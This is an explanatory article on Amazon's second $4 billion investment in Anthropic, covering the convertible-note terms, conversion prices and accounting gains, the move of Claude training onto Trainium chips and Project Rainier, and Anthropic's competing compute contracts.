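# Amazon's second $4 billion investment in Anthropic, November 2024

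## What Amazon and Anthropic agreed in November 2024

On 22 November 2024, Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Amazon had already invested $4 billion under a September 2023 agreement, so this brought its total to $8 billion. At the same time, Anthropic named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, its primary training partner, meaning the main but not the only supplier of the computers it uses to train its models. This investment is separate from the $5 billion that Amazon announced in 2026.

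Amazon and Anthropic announced the deal in two short statements and did not publish the contracts. Many of the terms became public only in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to list its shares and published its financing agreements with Amazon and other suppliers (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 in the biggest public stock offering ever, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (ABC News, 2026).

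### The two companies and their first deal

Former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. By late 2024 it had become one of OpenAI's closest rivals, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Invests an Additional $4B in AI Firm Anthropic* (2024). Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety and research company. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". These interests have no fixed ranking, so taking billions from a commercial investor is compatible with the legal form. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested,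 can elect a majority of the board.

Amazon was Anthropic's supplier, reseller and competitor as well as its investor. AWS rents out computing power and had 31 percent of the world market for enterprise cloud infrastructure, according to CRN's *AWS, Amazon CEOs On ‘Remarkable’ New $4 Billion Anthropic Investment And Partnership*. It also designs two kinds of AI chips: Trainium for training models, and Inferentia for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Its Bedrock service sells customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Amazon also builds its own models, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) noted when it released a staff study of such partnerships in January 2025.

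Most of these ties dated from the first deal. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. It invested $1.25 billion at first and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. Quartz reported that AWS had never invested more in an outside company. Anthropic made AWS its primary cloud provider for "mission critical workloads", including safety research and the development of future models, and planned to do most of its computing there. It also made a long-term commitment to offer its future models on Bedrock, and Amazon's engineers could build Claude into Amazon products.

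Tech Monitor, reporting on a review by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, noted that neither the supply of computing nor the commitment to Bedrock was exclusive. The CMA closed that review in September 2024. *Amazon just threw another $4 billion at startup Anthropic* (Associated Press, 2024) reported that Anthropic's British revenue and its combined market share with Amazon in Britain were too small to justify an in-depth investigation under the country's merger rules.

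### The announcements of 22 November

Anthropic and Amazon each published a statement about the new deal; Amazon's is titled *Amazon and Anthropic deepen strategic collaboration* (2024). The two statements differ in emphasis and in places in substance, and several of their promises date from 2023.

| Term | First deal, September 2023 | Anthropic's statement, November 2024 | Amazon's statement, November 2024 |
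|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $4 billion | $4 billion more, $8 billion in total | $4 billion more |
| Ownership | Minority position | Amazon remains a minority investor | No mention |
| Role of AWS | Primary cloud provider | Primary cloud and training partner | Primary training partner and still primary cloud provider |
| Chips | Trainium and Inferentia to build, train and deploy future models | A plan to train the most advanced models on Trainium; no mention of Inferentia | Trainium and Inferentia to train and deploy future models |
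| Fine-tuning on customers' data | Early access for AWS customers | Available on Bedrock; no mention of exclusivity | For a period, available only to AWS customers on each new model |

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of data through it to build its abilities, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. AWS's new title, "primary training partner", overlaps with its 2023 title, "primary cloud provider", which already covered the development of future models. The new title is more specific because it refers to training, the work for which a developer needs the most hardware. Neither company said what share of Anthropic's training AWS would have to handle to count as primary.

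Amazon described Anthropic's use of its chips in broader terms than Anthropic did. Amazon wrote that Anthropic "will use" Trainium and Inferentia chips for its future foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as Claude. The line under Amazon's headline was narrower and referred only to Trainium and Anthropic's "largest foundation models". Anthropic wrote of efficiency gains on Trainium that "we plan to leverage to train our most advanced foundation models", which is a statement of intent, not a promise. Anthropic gave more detail than Amazon about the engineering. Its staff were working with Annapurna Labs, the AWS division that designs Trainium, and writing low-level kernels, small programs that directly control how a chip carries out its calculations. They were also contributing to Neuron, the AWS software that developers use to run models on these chips.

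Amazon said that under the new deal AWS customers would get early access to fine-tuning with their own data, a benefit they would "uniquely enjoy for each model for a period of time". It did not say how long that period would be. Fine-tuning a model means training it a little further on a narrower body of data so that it does better at a particular job. In 2023, for example, the legal publisher LexisNexis was working with AWS and Anthropic on a fine-tuned version of Claude 2 for legal research and drafting. Companies that bought Claude through another channel could still use new models but would have to wait to fine-tune them. Anthropic's statement covered fine-tuning on Bedrock, with Claude 3 Haiku as the example, but left out the early access.

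Neither company disclosed Anthropic's valuation or the percentage Amazon owned. Wood (2024), in *Amazon ploughs another $4 billion into Anthropic*, cited only a September report, based on one unnamed investor, that Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. According to GeekWire, Google had reportedly paid $300 million for 10% of Anthropic in an earlier funding round; at the valuations under discussion in September 2024, the same sum would have bought 1% or less.

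Both companies also left out the form of the investment, how many chips Anthropic had agreed to use, and by when. Fortune (2026) reported from an Amazon filing that Amazon's holding consisted of nonvoting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

GeekWire reported that the new investment gave Amazon no seat on Anthropic's board or on its trust. The two statements don't mention votes, vetoes or rights to information, but this is weak evidence that Amazon had no such rights, because the 2023 announcement didn't mention any either. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* later revealed that the first deal gave Amazon the right to be consulted on significant business issues, and to hear first of any potential change of control so that it could make a counteroffer.

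### The reported condition on chips

On 7 November, two weeks before the announcement, the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon was discussing a second multibillion-dollar investment similar to the first (Gardizy, 2024, *Amazon Discussing New Multibillion-Dollar Investment in Anthropic*). This time, Amazon was asking Anthropic to use a large number of servers with Amazon's own chips, while Anthropic preferred Amazon servers with chips from Nvidia, the market leader. Gardizy attributed this to one person involved in the discussions. Amazon did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, and Anthropic declined to comment.

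The size of the investment might depend on how many Amazon chips Anthropic agreed to use, according to The Decoder's fuller account of the same report, *Amazon wants Anthropic to switch from Nvidia to Amazon chips*. The Decoder also gave two reasons Anthropic might hesitate. Trainium's software was less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Amazon also does not supply its chips to other companies' data centres, so the more of its training Anthropic adapted to Trainium, the harder it would be to move that work to another cloud or to its own facilities.

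The announcements broadly fit this account. Amazon invested, Anthropic named AWS its training partner, and both companies emphasised Trainium. But Anthropic had already promised in September 2023 to train and deploy its future models on Trainium and Inferentia, in almost the same words that Amazon used fourteen months later. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had nevertheless continued to rely mainly on Nvidia hardware in Amazon's data centres. If so, the 2024 wording alone does not show that Anthropic had conceded more. The joint engineering that Anthropic described is better evidence of a change, because a company has little reason to write kernels for a chip unless it plans to run large jobs on it. The scale of later construction, which included a cluster of Trainium2 chips called Project Rainier, also suggests a change.

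The announcements do not establish that the money was conditional. Neither company linked the investment to a quantity of chips, and the final figure of $4 billion, the same as the first investment, gives no sign that the amount depended on how many chips Anthropic used. Amazon probably pressed Anthropic to use more of its chips and succeeded. The claim that Amazon would otherwise have refused to invest rests on The Information's single source.

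### What each side stood to gain

Amazon needed a demanding customer for Trainium. To compete with Nvidia, it had to persuade developers that they could train a leading model on its chips. Hemmadi (2024) wrote in *Amazon doubles its bet on Anthropic with another US$4B investment* that the deal gave Amazon "a marquee user" for them. Amazon's executives had claimed that the chips could cut training costs by as much as 50 percent compared with Nvidia's, according to DeepLearning.AI's *AI Power Couple Recommits*. CRN reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the day of the announcement that Anthropic was excited about Trainium's "price-performance advantage". Amazon had an interest in promoting its chips, and these claims would gain more support from an OpenAI rival training its best models on Trainium than from advertising. Every workload that moved to Trainium would also reduce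 Amazon's dependence on expensive Nvidia hardware.

The investment also benefited Amazon's cloud business. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covered Amazon's partnership with Anthropic and two others. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the report, such agreements commit the AI developer to spend a large proportion of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Part of Amazon's investment could therefore return to AWS as revenue, while Amazon still stood to gain from Anthropic's growth. Claude also drew customers to Bedrock. Amazon's statement listed many companies that used Claude there and named twelve that had recently moved their AI work to AWS from other providers.

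The first attraction for Anthropic was the money. It had raised $9.7 billion by early November 2024, against OpenAI's $21.9 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon reportedly mulls another multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic* (2024), so Amazon's $4 billion equalled about two-fifths of its total funding until then. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion and arranged a $4 billion line of credit with a group of banks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest another $4B in Anthropic* (2024). A developer with far less money than its rivals would struggle to pay for training runs of the same size. Amazon could also offer computing power, some say in the design of future chips, and a sales channel that already reached tens of thousands of organisations. Through that channel, US government customers could use Claude in the AWS regions for secret and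 top secret work.

Google, like Amazon, sold computing to Anthropic, owned part of it and competed with it in AI models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested $500 million in 2023 and promised another $1.5 billion over time, RTÉ reported. *AI Power Couple Recommits* says that Anthropic agreed to use Google's cloud in return for that $2 billion. Google's role helps to explain why AWS became Anthropic's "primary" partner and not its sole one. A second supplier gave Anthropic an alternative if Amazon's chips disappointed or Amazon demanded tougher terms, while the new title ranked Amazon ahead of a direct cloud rival. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was seeking to unwind Google's investment. If the department had succeeded, Anthropic would probably have relied more heavily on Amazon.

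## How the $4 billion was paid and turned into shares

Amazon lent Anthropic its second $4 billion, like its first, through convertible notes instead of buying shares. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, the notes from the second investment probably gave Amazon a claim on about 792 million shares, worth about $66 billion at the listing price of $83.

### How the notes work

Amazon pays cash and receives a note for the same amount, called the principal. Anthropic records the note as a debt to Amazon. If Amazon later converts the note, Anthropic cancels the debt and issues shares to Amazon. The number of shares is the principal divided by the conversion price. At a conversion price of $5.05, for example, a note for $101 million becomes 20 million shares, regardless of their market price that day.

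This arrangement protected Amazon if Anthropic failed, because Amazon would have been a creditor, with a claim on Anthropic's assets ahead of shareholders. It also let Amazon become a shareholder at the old price if Anthropic succeeded.

The shares Amazon receives carry no vote. Before the listing, Amazon received preferred stock, which became Class N common stock at the listing. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N stock has the same rights as the Class A stock sold to the public, except on voting and conversion. It generally converts to Class A stock, with one vote per share, when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the lack of a vote should not much reduce the price Amazon could get for its shares.

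### When the money arrived

Amazon paid the second $4 billion over about a year. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the first quarter of that year, reports that the company bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. Amazon had finished paying the first $4 billion in March 2024, so the other $4 billion was the second investment. The instalments were probably about $1.3 billion in late 2024, $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the fourth. The filing gives only the $8.0 billion total, and the 2024 figure is what remains of the second $4 billion after subtracting the other two instalments.

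Amazon converted some of the notes into nonvoting preferred stock in the first quarter of 2025, before it had finished buying them all, and converted more in the first quarter of 2026.

### The conversion prices

The conversion prices stayed secret for almost two years after the deal. Fortune still described the conversion terms as undisclosed in June 2026. In November, Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported from Anthropic's filing that the notes have two conversion prices, about $2.09 a share for one year's notes and about $5.05 for the other's. The lower price presumably applies to the 2023 notes and the higher one to the 2024 notes. Both prices are adjusted for the ten-for-one share split of September 2026 and equal about $20.90 and $50.50 before the split.

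According to Rijo, Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the contracts it published. The totals in its final prospectus can still be used to check the two figures. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter's reading of the prospectus, that Amazon's notes had $6.2 billion of principal outstanding just before the listing. Amazon could convert them into 1,840,444,962 shares, at an average price of about $3.37 each.

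Suppose that all of the second investment was still in notes. The calculation is then:

- $4.0 billion at $5.05 a share gives about 792 million shares.
- The remaining $2.2 billion, at $2.09 a share, gives about 1,053 million shares.
- Together they give about 1,845 million shares, within 0.3% of the total in the prospectus.

The calculation also works in the other direction. If *a* is the principal in billions of dollars that converts at $2.09, and *b* the principal that converts at $5.05, the two totals give two equations:

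*a* + *b* = 6.2

*a* / 2.09 + *b* / 5.05 = 1.84

The solution is about $2.2 billion for *a* and $4.0 billion for *b*. Because the $6.2 billion is rounded, *b* could be anywhere from about $3.9 billion to $4.1 billion. This suggests that Amazon had converted little or none of the second investment before the listing, and that its two earlier conversions used notes from 2023.

Amazon's accounts support that inference. In the first quarter of 2026, the value of its Anthropic preferred stock rose by $17.2 billion. A higher valuation of stock it already owned accounted for $12.3 billion, which leaves about $4.9 billion for newly converted notes. Amazon booked a gain of $4.5 billion on those notes, so it had paid about $0.4 billion for them, and their value had grown roughly twelvefold. A conversion price of $5.05 would imply that each share was worth about $60, more than investors paid a few months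 later, when Anthropic's valuation was two and a half times as high. A price of $2.09 would imply about $25 a share, which fits Anthropic's valuation when the notes converted.

If the whole $4.0 billion converts at about $5.05 a share, so do the instalments Amazon paid in 2025. At the end of that year, Amazon valued its outstanding notes at $45.8 billion, or roughly $22 for each share they could become. An instalment of $1.4 billion in the fourth quarter would have bought a claim on about 277 million shares, worth some $6 billion at that valuation. Amazon therefore seems to have paid a price late in the year that had long been below the value of Anthropic's shares.

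### The 12% cap and the stake at the listing

Amazon did not convert all its notes when Anthropic listed. The contract bars conversions that would take Amazon's stake in Anthropic above 12% unless Amazon waives the limit, which it chose not to do. Google has a similar ownership cap of 14.99%.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, notes converted into 292.8 million shares at the listing. With its earlier preferred stock, that gave Amazon 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the 13.2 billion outstanding. Notes convertible into the other 1.55 billion shares stayed in place as "rollover notes". These convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. There would be more room if Anthropic issued more shares or Amazon sold some. Anthropic must repay any remaining notes in cash at maturity.

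Although Amazon held 14.6%, its stake as measured under the contract must have been at or below the 12% cap, because the cap left room for some notes to convert at the listing. The contract may count shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' stock options. Amazon's holding would be exactly 12% of 16.1 billion shares, and Cape Fear Advisors' widest count, which includes options, unvested employee stock and Amazon's own rollover notes, is 18.1 billion. Or the contract may exclude some of Amazon's shares, such as the stock it bought for cash in 2026. The published totals fit either explanation.

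Full conversion would add 1.55 billion shares to both Amazon's holding and Anthropic's total, giving Amazon 3.48 billion of 14.8 billion shares, or 23.6%. That figure describes Amazon's economic interest better than 14.6% does, because the rollover notes rise and fall in value with the shares. Before the filing, outsiders had to estimate this interest from Amazon's balance sheet. Amazon valued its Anthropic stock and notes at $190.4 billion in June 2026. INDmoney, an investment app, divided that amount by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation and got 19.7%.

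Amazon loses little by waiting to convert. The number of shares it can claim stays the same as long as the market price remains above the conversion price. If the market price fell below that, the rollover notes would convert at the lower price and Amazon would get more shares. At $83, however, Anthropic's shares would have to lose more than nine-tenths of their value before this protection mattered. Until it converts, Amazon also keeps a creditor's right to repayment.

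### How the gains reached Amazon's accounts

Amazon reported tens of billions of dollars in profit from Anthropic without selling a share, because accounting rules treat notes and stock differently.

Amazon records the notes at fair value, an estimate of what a buyer would pay for them. When the estimate rises, Amazon records the gain in "accumulated other comprehensive income", a part of shareholders' equity that is not counted in profit. When Amazon converts a note, it moves the gain on that note into profit. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2025) shows the first such transfer, $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The second was $4.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

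Amazon instead values its preferred stock at the last price it can observe, such as the price in a new funding round, and adds any increase directly to profit. This produced the $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026. A gain of $50.5 billion followed in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, after investors bought shares at $58.90 in a round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

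| Date | Amazon's value for the notes | Amazon's value for the preferred stock |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $45.8 billion | $14.8 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $42.2 billion | $32.0 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $97.9 billion | $92.5 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $146.2 billion | $92.5 billion |

The last two rows show the effect of the different rules. Between June and September, the notes gained $48 billion in value because Amazon's estimate took account of the expected listing. The preferred stock's value hardly changed because there was no new funding round to set a price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding it Up* that, by the end of September, Amazon was valuing Anthropic at about $79 a share through the notes and $56 a share through the preferred stock.

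These gains made Amazon's profit a poor measure of how its own business was doing. In the first quarter of 2026, the two Anthropic gains came to $16.8 billion, more than two-fifths of Amazon's pre-tax income of $39.8 billion. They brought in no cash, and Amazon subtracts such gains from profit in its cash flow statement. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's private investments produced gains of $62.9 billion, mostly from Anthropic stock, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

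Probably almost none of that profit came from the second investment. If Amazon had not converted the 2024 notes before the listing, the gains on them were still recorded in shareholders' equity at the end of September. The profit came from the converted 2023 notes and from stock that Amazon bought in 2026.

The notes are a debt for Anthropic, so it records a loss when their value rises. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Anthropic took a charge of $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which also involved no cash. At the end of September, Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Some gap is normal because the issuer's own credit affects how it values its debt, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for the size of this one. At the listing price, the shares underlying the notes were later worth $152.8 billion, more than either estimate.

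### The return on the second investment

Headlines about Amazon's gain combine investments made at very different prices. The table shows the second investment separately, valuing every share at $83 and counting the rollover notes as if Amazon had converted them. The split between the 2023 and 2024 notes is based on the inference above.

| Part of the holding | Amount invested | Shares | Value at $83 | Multiple |
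|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second investment | $4.0 billion | 0.79 billion | $66 billion | 16 |
| 2023 notes still outstanding just before the listing | $2.2 billion | 1.05 billion | $87 billion | 40 |
| 2023 notes converted earlier, and stock bought in 2026 | $11.8 billion | 1.64 billion | $136 billion | 12 |
| Whole holding | $18.0 billion | 3.48 billion | $289 billion | 16 |

The second investment and Amazon's whole holding by coincidence both grew about sixteenfold. The overall figure combines a much higher return on the 2023 notes with a lower one on the $10 billion that Amazon invested in 2026. The second investment accounts for a little under a quarter of the holding's value.

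The fixed price gave Amazon far more stock per dollar than Anthropic's other suppliers received. Seven of them, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of stock at whatever price the listing set. At $83, they received 313 million shares. Amazon's $4 billion gave it a claim on about two and a half times as many. Because the listing price was above the $74 midpoint of the expected range, the seven suppliers received 38 million fewer shares than they would have at the midpoint. The number of shares behind Amazon's notes stayed the same, and the value of those shares rose by $16.6 billion.

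These are paper gains. Amazon's full claim was worth more than three times the $81.3 billion raised in the public offering, so selling much of it quickly would probably push the price down.

### What Amazon added in 2026

In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion, this time by buying nonvoting preferred stock directly. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported a valuation of $350 billion before the new money. Other investors had invested at a $380 billion valuation in February, and Anthropic had since received offers valuing it at more than $800 billion. Amazon again bought at a favourable price, but it no longer had the protection of a loan.

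Amazon also agreed to provide a facility of up to $20 billion, which Anthropic can draw on when it chooses. None of the money was available at the start, and Amazon releases it in stages as AWS delivers computing capacity under a wider agreement that commits Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion on AWS. Amazon would have received new convertible notes for any money Anthropic drew before the listing, but now receives common stock instead. The facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing.

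The same agreement gave Amazon an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, and any amount it invested this way would be deducted from the facility. Amazon appears to have used the full option within months. By the end of July, only $15 billion of the facility remained, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that Amazon listed $18 billion invested in Anthropic. That total matches $8 billion of notes plus two $5 billion stock purchases.

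The 2026 facility ties money to computing more explicitly than anything the companies announced in November 2024, when only one unnamed source linked the size of the investment to Anthropic's use of Amazon's chips. The 2026 contract includes such a link, but the money depends on how much computing capacity AWS delivers. If AWS falls behind, Anthropic has to wait for both the capacity and the money. Anthropic blacked out the units of capacity in the published contract, so outsiders cannot calculate how much AWS must deliver to release each billion dollars.

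## How Anthropic came to train its models on Amazon's chips

Less than a year after the second investment, AWS was running a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million of these chips. But it also trains Claude on chips from Google and Nvidia, and has committed to spend more with Google than with AWS.

### What moving from Nvidia to Trainium demands

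Trainium is an accelerator, a chip designed to multiply large grids of numbers, the arithmetic that takes up most of an AI model's running time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Google designs its own, called TPUs.

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler translates the code into instructions for a particular accelerator. AWS's Neuron software contains the compiler for Trainium, the libraries that run the translated program, and tools for speeding it up. Amazon (2024) promised customers they could keep their existing code with few changes.

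But a model that runs on a new chip may not run fast. A compiler has to handle many different models, so the instructions it generates can leave parts of the chip idle. On a million chips, a 1% loss of efficiency is equivalent to losing 10,000 chips. Large developers therefore write kernels by hand for the operations that take the most time.

A kernel written for an Nvidia GPU is of little use on Trainium because the chips are structured differently. Nvidia's H100 has 528 small cores for multiplying grids of numbers, according to Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Trainium2 has eight large cores, each with four engines for different kinds of calculation. One engine multiplies grids of numbers, while another handles steps in which each result depends on many inputs. Programmers try to keep all the engines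 busy at once. In attention, the step where a model works out which earlier words matter to the current one, the second engine can process one block of results while the first multiplies another.

Anthropic's engineers were writing such kernels in November 2024. Neither company said in its announcement which operations the kernels covered or how much time they saved.

Anthropic had promised in 2023 to train on Amazon's chips, but the first generation of Trainium was poorly suited to large models. Patel and colleagues blamed this on uncompetitive networking and on software bugs. Amazon used those chips for simpler internal models, such as those for fraud detection, and for inference, including some of Anthropic's.

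The joint work was also meant to improve later chips. Amazon wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic gave Annapurna Labs direct feedback from Claude's training workloads. Engineers from the two companies were in contact almost daily, on everything from small optimisations to the architecture of the next chips. SemiAnalysis's *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) described Trainium2 as "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". SemiAnalysis believed that Anthropic had been heavily involved in a new server design, due in 2026, that uses switches to connect every chip to every other.

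None of these accounts identifies a feature of a finished chip that came from Anthropic, so the company's influence is hard to judge. The second investment cannot have shaped the design of Trainium2, because AWS released that chip less than two weeks later. Any effect on the hardware would have come in Trainium3 and later chips.

### Trainium2 and the claims about its price

AWS sells Trainium2 in servers of 16 chips. It also links four servers into an UltraServer, which works as a single machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference* gives the specifications below. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, measured here using low-precision 8-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which chips can read data from their memory.

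| Unit | Chips | Peak computing power | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chip | 1 | 1.3 petaflops | 96 GB | 2.9 TB per second |
| Trn2 server | 16 | 20.8 petaflops | 1.5 TB | 46 TB per second |
| UltraServer | 64 | 83 petaflops | 6 TB | 185 TB per second |

The UltraServer matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers have to split it across many chips, which constantly exchange results. Chips in the same UltraServer do this over fast direct links. The network between UltraServers is about 26 times slower, by Patel and colleagues' figures, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic among the 64 chips within each one. They also have to plan around the layout of the links, because Trainium2 chips connect directly only to their neighbours in a grid, whereas Nvidia's switches let any chip in a group reach any other.

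AWS claimed that Trainium2 servers offered 30 to 40 percent more computing per dollar than its current GPU servers, the P5e and P5en, which use Nvidia's H200 chip. AWS set the prices for both kinds of server and did not say which models or tasks it had used in the comparison. It was already installing Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis later compared Trainium2 with one of those newer products, Nvidia's GB200. They found that the GB200 had nearly four times the computing power per chip and almost three times the memory bandwidth. Counting the full cost of owning and running each system, they estimated that Nvidia was well ahead on cost per unit of effective training computation, but that Trainium2 was highly competitive on cost per unit of memory bandwidth.

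They argued that this suited Anthropic because the company relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever produced the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is much of the work. The chips must read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text, so they often spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

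This was a cost model based partly on specifications, not a timed test of the two chips. It does not refute the AWS claim, which concerned an older Nvidia chip, but it suggests that Trainium2's advantage depended on the task. It also gives a commercial reason, apart from any pressure from Amazon, for Anthropic to choose a chip that was slower by its specifications.

### Project Rainier

In December 2024, Amazon announced Project Rainier, a planned cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips with more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its existing models. Patel and colleagues put the planned number at 400,000 and identified a campus in Indiana as the main site. They warned that coordinating a training run across so many chips would be difficult, and that Anthropic would need major advances in methods that let groups of chips work without constantly waiting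 for each other.

By September 2025, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, AWS was finishing construction of three campuses for Anthropic with a combined capacity of more than 1.3 gigawatts. They thought the sites were not yet earning much, and reported problems in assembling the Trainium systems.

Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025) dates the launch of Project Rainier to 29 October 2025. Amazon said the cluster was fully operational, with nearly half a million chips across several US data centres, including in St. Joseph County, Indiana. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) reports that the Indiana campus cost $11 billion and handles both training and inference.

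The one-million-chip figure often cited alongside Rainier covers all the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses. Amazon expected Anthropic to pass that number by the end of 2025. On an undated AWS page, James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, put the total at "almost a million", and Anthropic reported more than a million in April 2026. Amazon still gave Rainier's size as nearly half a million chips that month, so about half of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were apparently outside the cluster.

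Amazon did not say how much power Rainier used when it announced the launch, but this can be estimated from SemiAnalysis's figures of about 48 kilowatts per UltraServer, or 750 watts per chip. Half a million chips would draw about 375 megawatts, or 410 to 430 megawatts with cooling and other overheads. BTW Media's *AWS launches Project Rainier with 500,000 Trainium2 chips* gives the whole Indiana campus a much higher potential draw of 2.2 gigawatts, but AWS also planned to put ordinary servers and Nvidia chips there.

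The companies have said little about which versions of Claude depend on Trainium2. AWS wrote in December 2024 that a faster version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Bedrock already used these chips for inference. When discussing training, Amazon and Anthropic refer only to "Claude" or its future versions. In their announcements of December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, they do not name any model that Anthropic trained on Rainier, or say how many of the million chips are used for training and how many for inference. Anthropic clearly trains on Trainium, but these statements do not show that it has trained any particular Claude model entirely on Amazon's chips.

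### The 2026 agreement with AWS

In April 2026, alongside another $5 billion investment from Amazon, Anthropic publicly committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Its stock market filing later gave the minimum as $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036.

Anthropic owes this money "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg. If it spends less than the minimum, it must pay AWS the difference. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy the breach.

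In return, Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for training and running Claude, more than ten times the estimate given above for Rainier. It expected nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026. Dividing the $110 billion by the 5 gigawatts does not give a price per gigawatt, because the spending figure is a minimum and the capacity figure is a maximum.

The agreement covers Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processor and its Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with an option to buy later generations. Trainium3 has about twice the computing power of Trainium2 and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth, and an UltraServer holds up to 144 Trainium3 chips, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) judged that Amazon had been behind in AI chips for some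 time but was quickly becoming competitive.

Anthropic may eventually be able to use Trainium without renting it from AWS. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Amazon was testing the chips in other companies' data centres. Amazon had not named a customer or price.

### Google, Microsoft and the word "primary"

Anthropic's other contracts make it doubtful that AWS is its main supplier overall. The table shows Anthropic's four largest deals with companies that rent out computing capacity. The yearly figures spread each contract's total evenly over its term, although actual spending will probably rise as suppliers deliver more capacity.

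| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| AWS | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
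| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | About $33 billion | A maximum, not a minimum |

The Google and AWS minimums are similar in total, but Google's contract is almost three years shorter, so its yearly average is 50 percent higher. Anthropic also expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity from Google for 2028 to 2031. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that SpaceX supplies Nvidia GPUs under a series of deals Anthropic signed between May and October 2026. The AWS minimum is about an eighth of the $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure that Anthropic had signed for by November.

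Anthropic still called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner" when it announced a computing partnership with Google and Broadcom, a chip company. It added that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and matches each job to the most suitable chip. It has spent years building software to distribute work among them. Using several kinds of chip makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, but it has to maintain efficient code for each kind.

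Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Google Cloud handled most of Anthropic's inference, while AWS was building its new campuses mainly for training. They also said Google was Anthropic's preferred cloud partner in 2023 and 2024, although AWS had been its "primary" cloud provider since September 2023. If they were right, "primary training partner" fairly described where AWS was heading in 2025, but "primary cloud provider" was doubtful.

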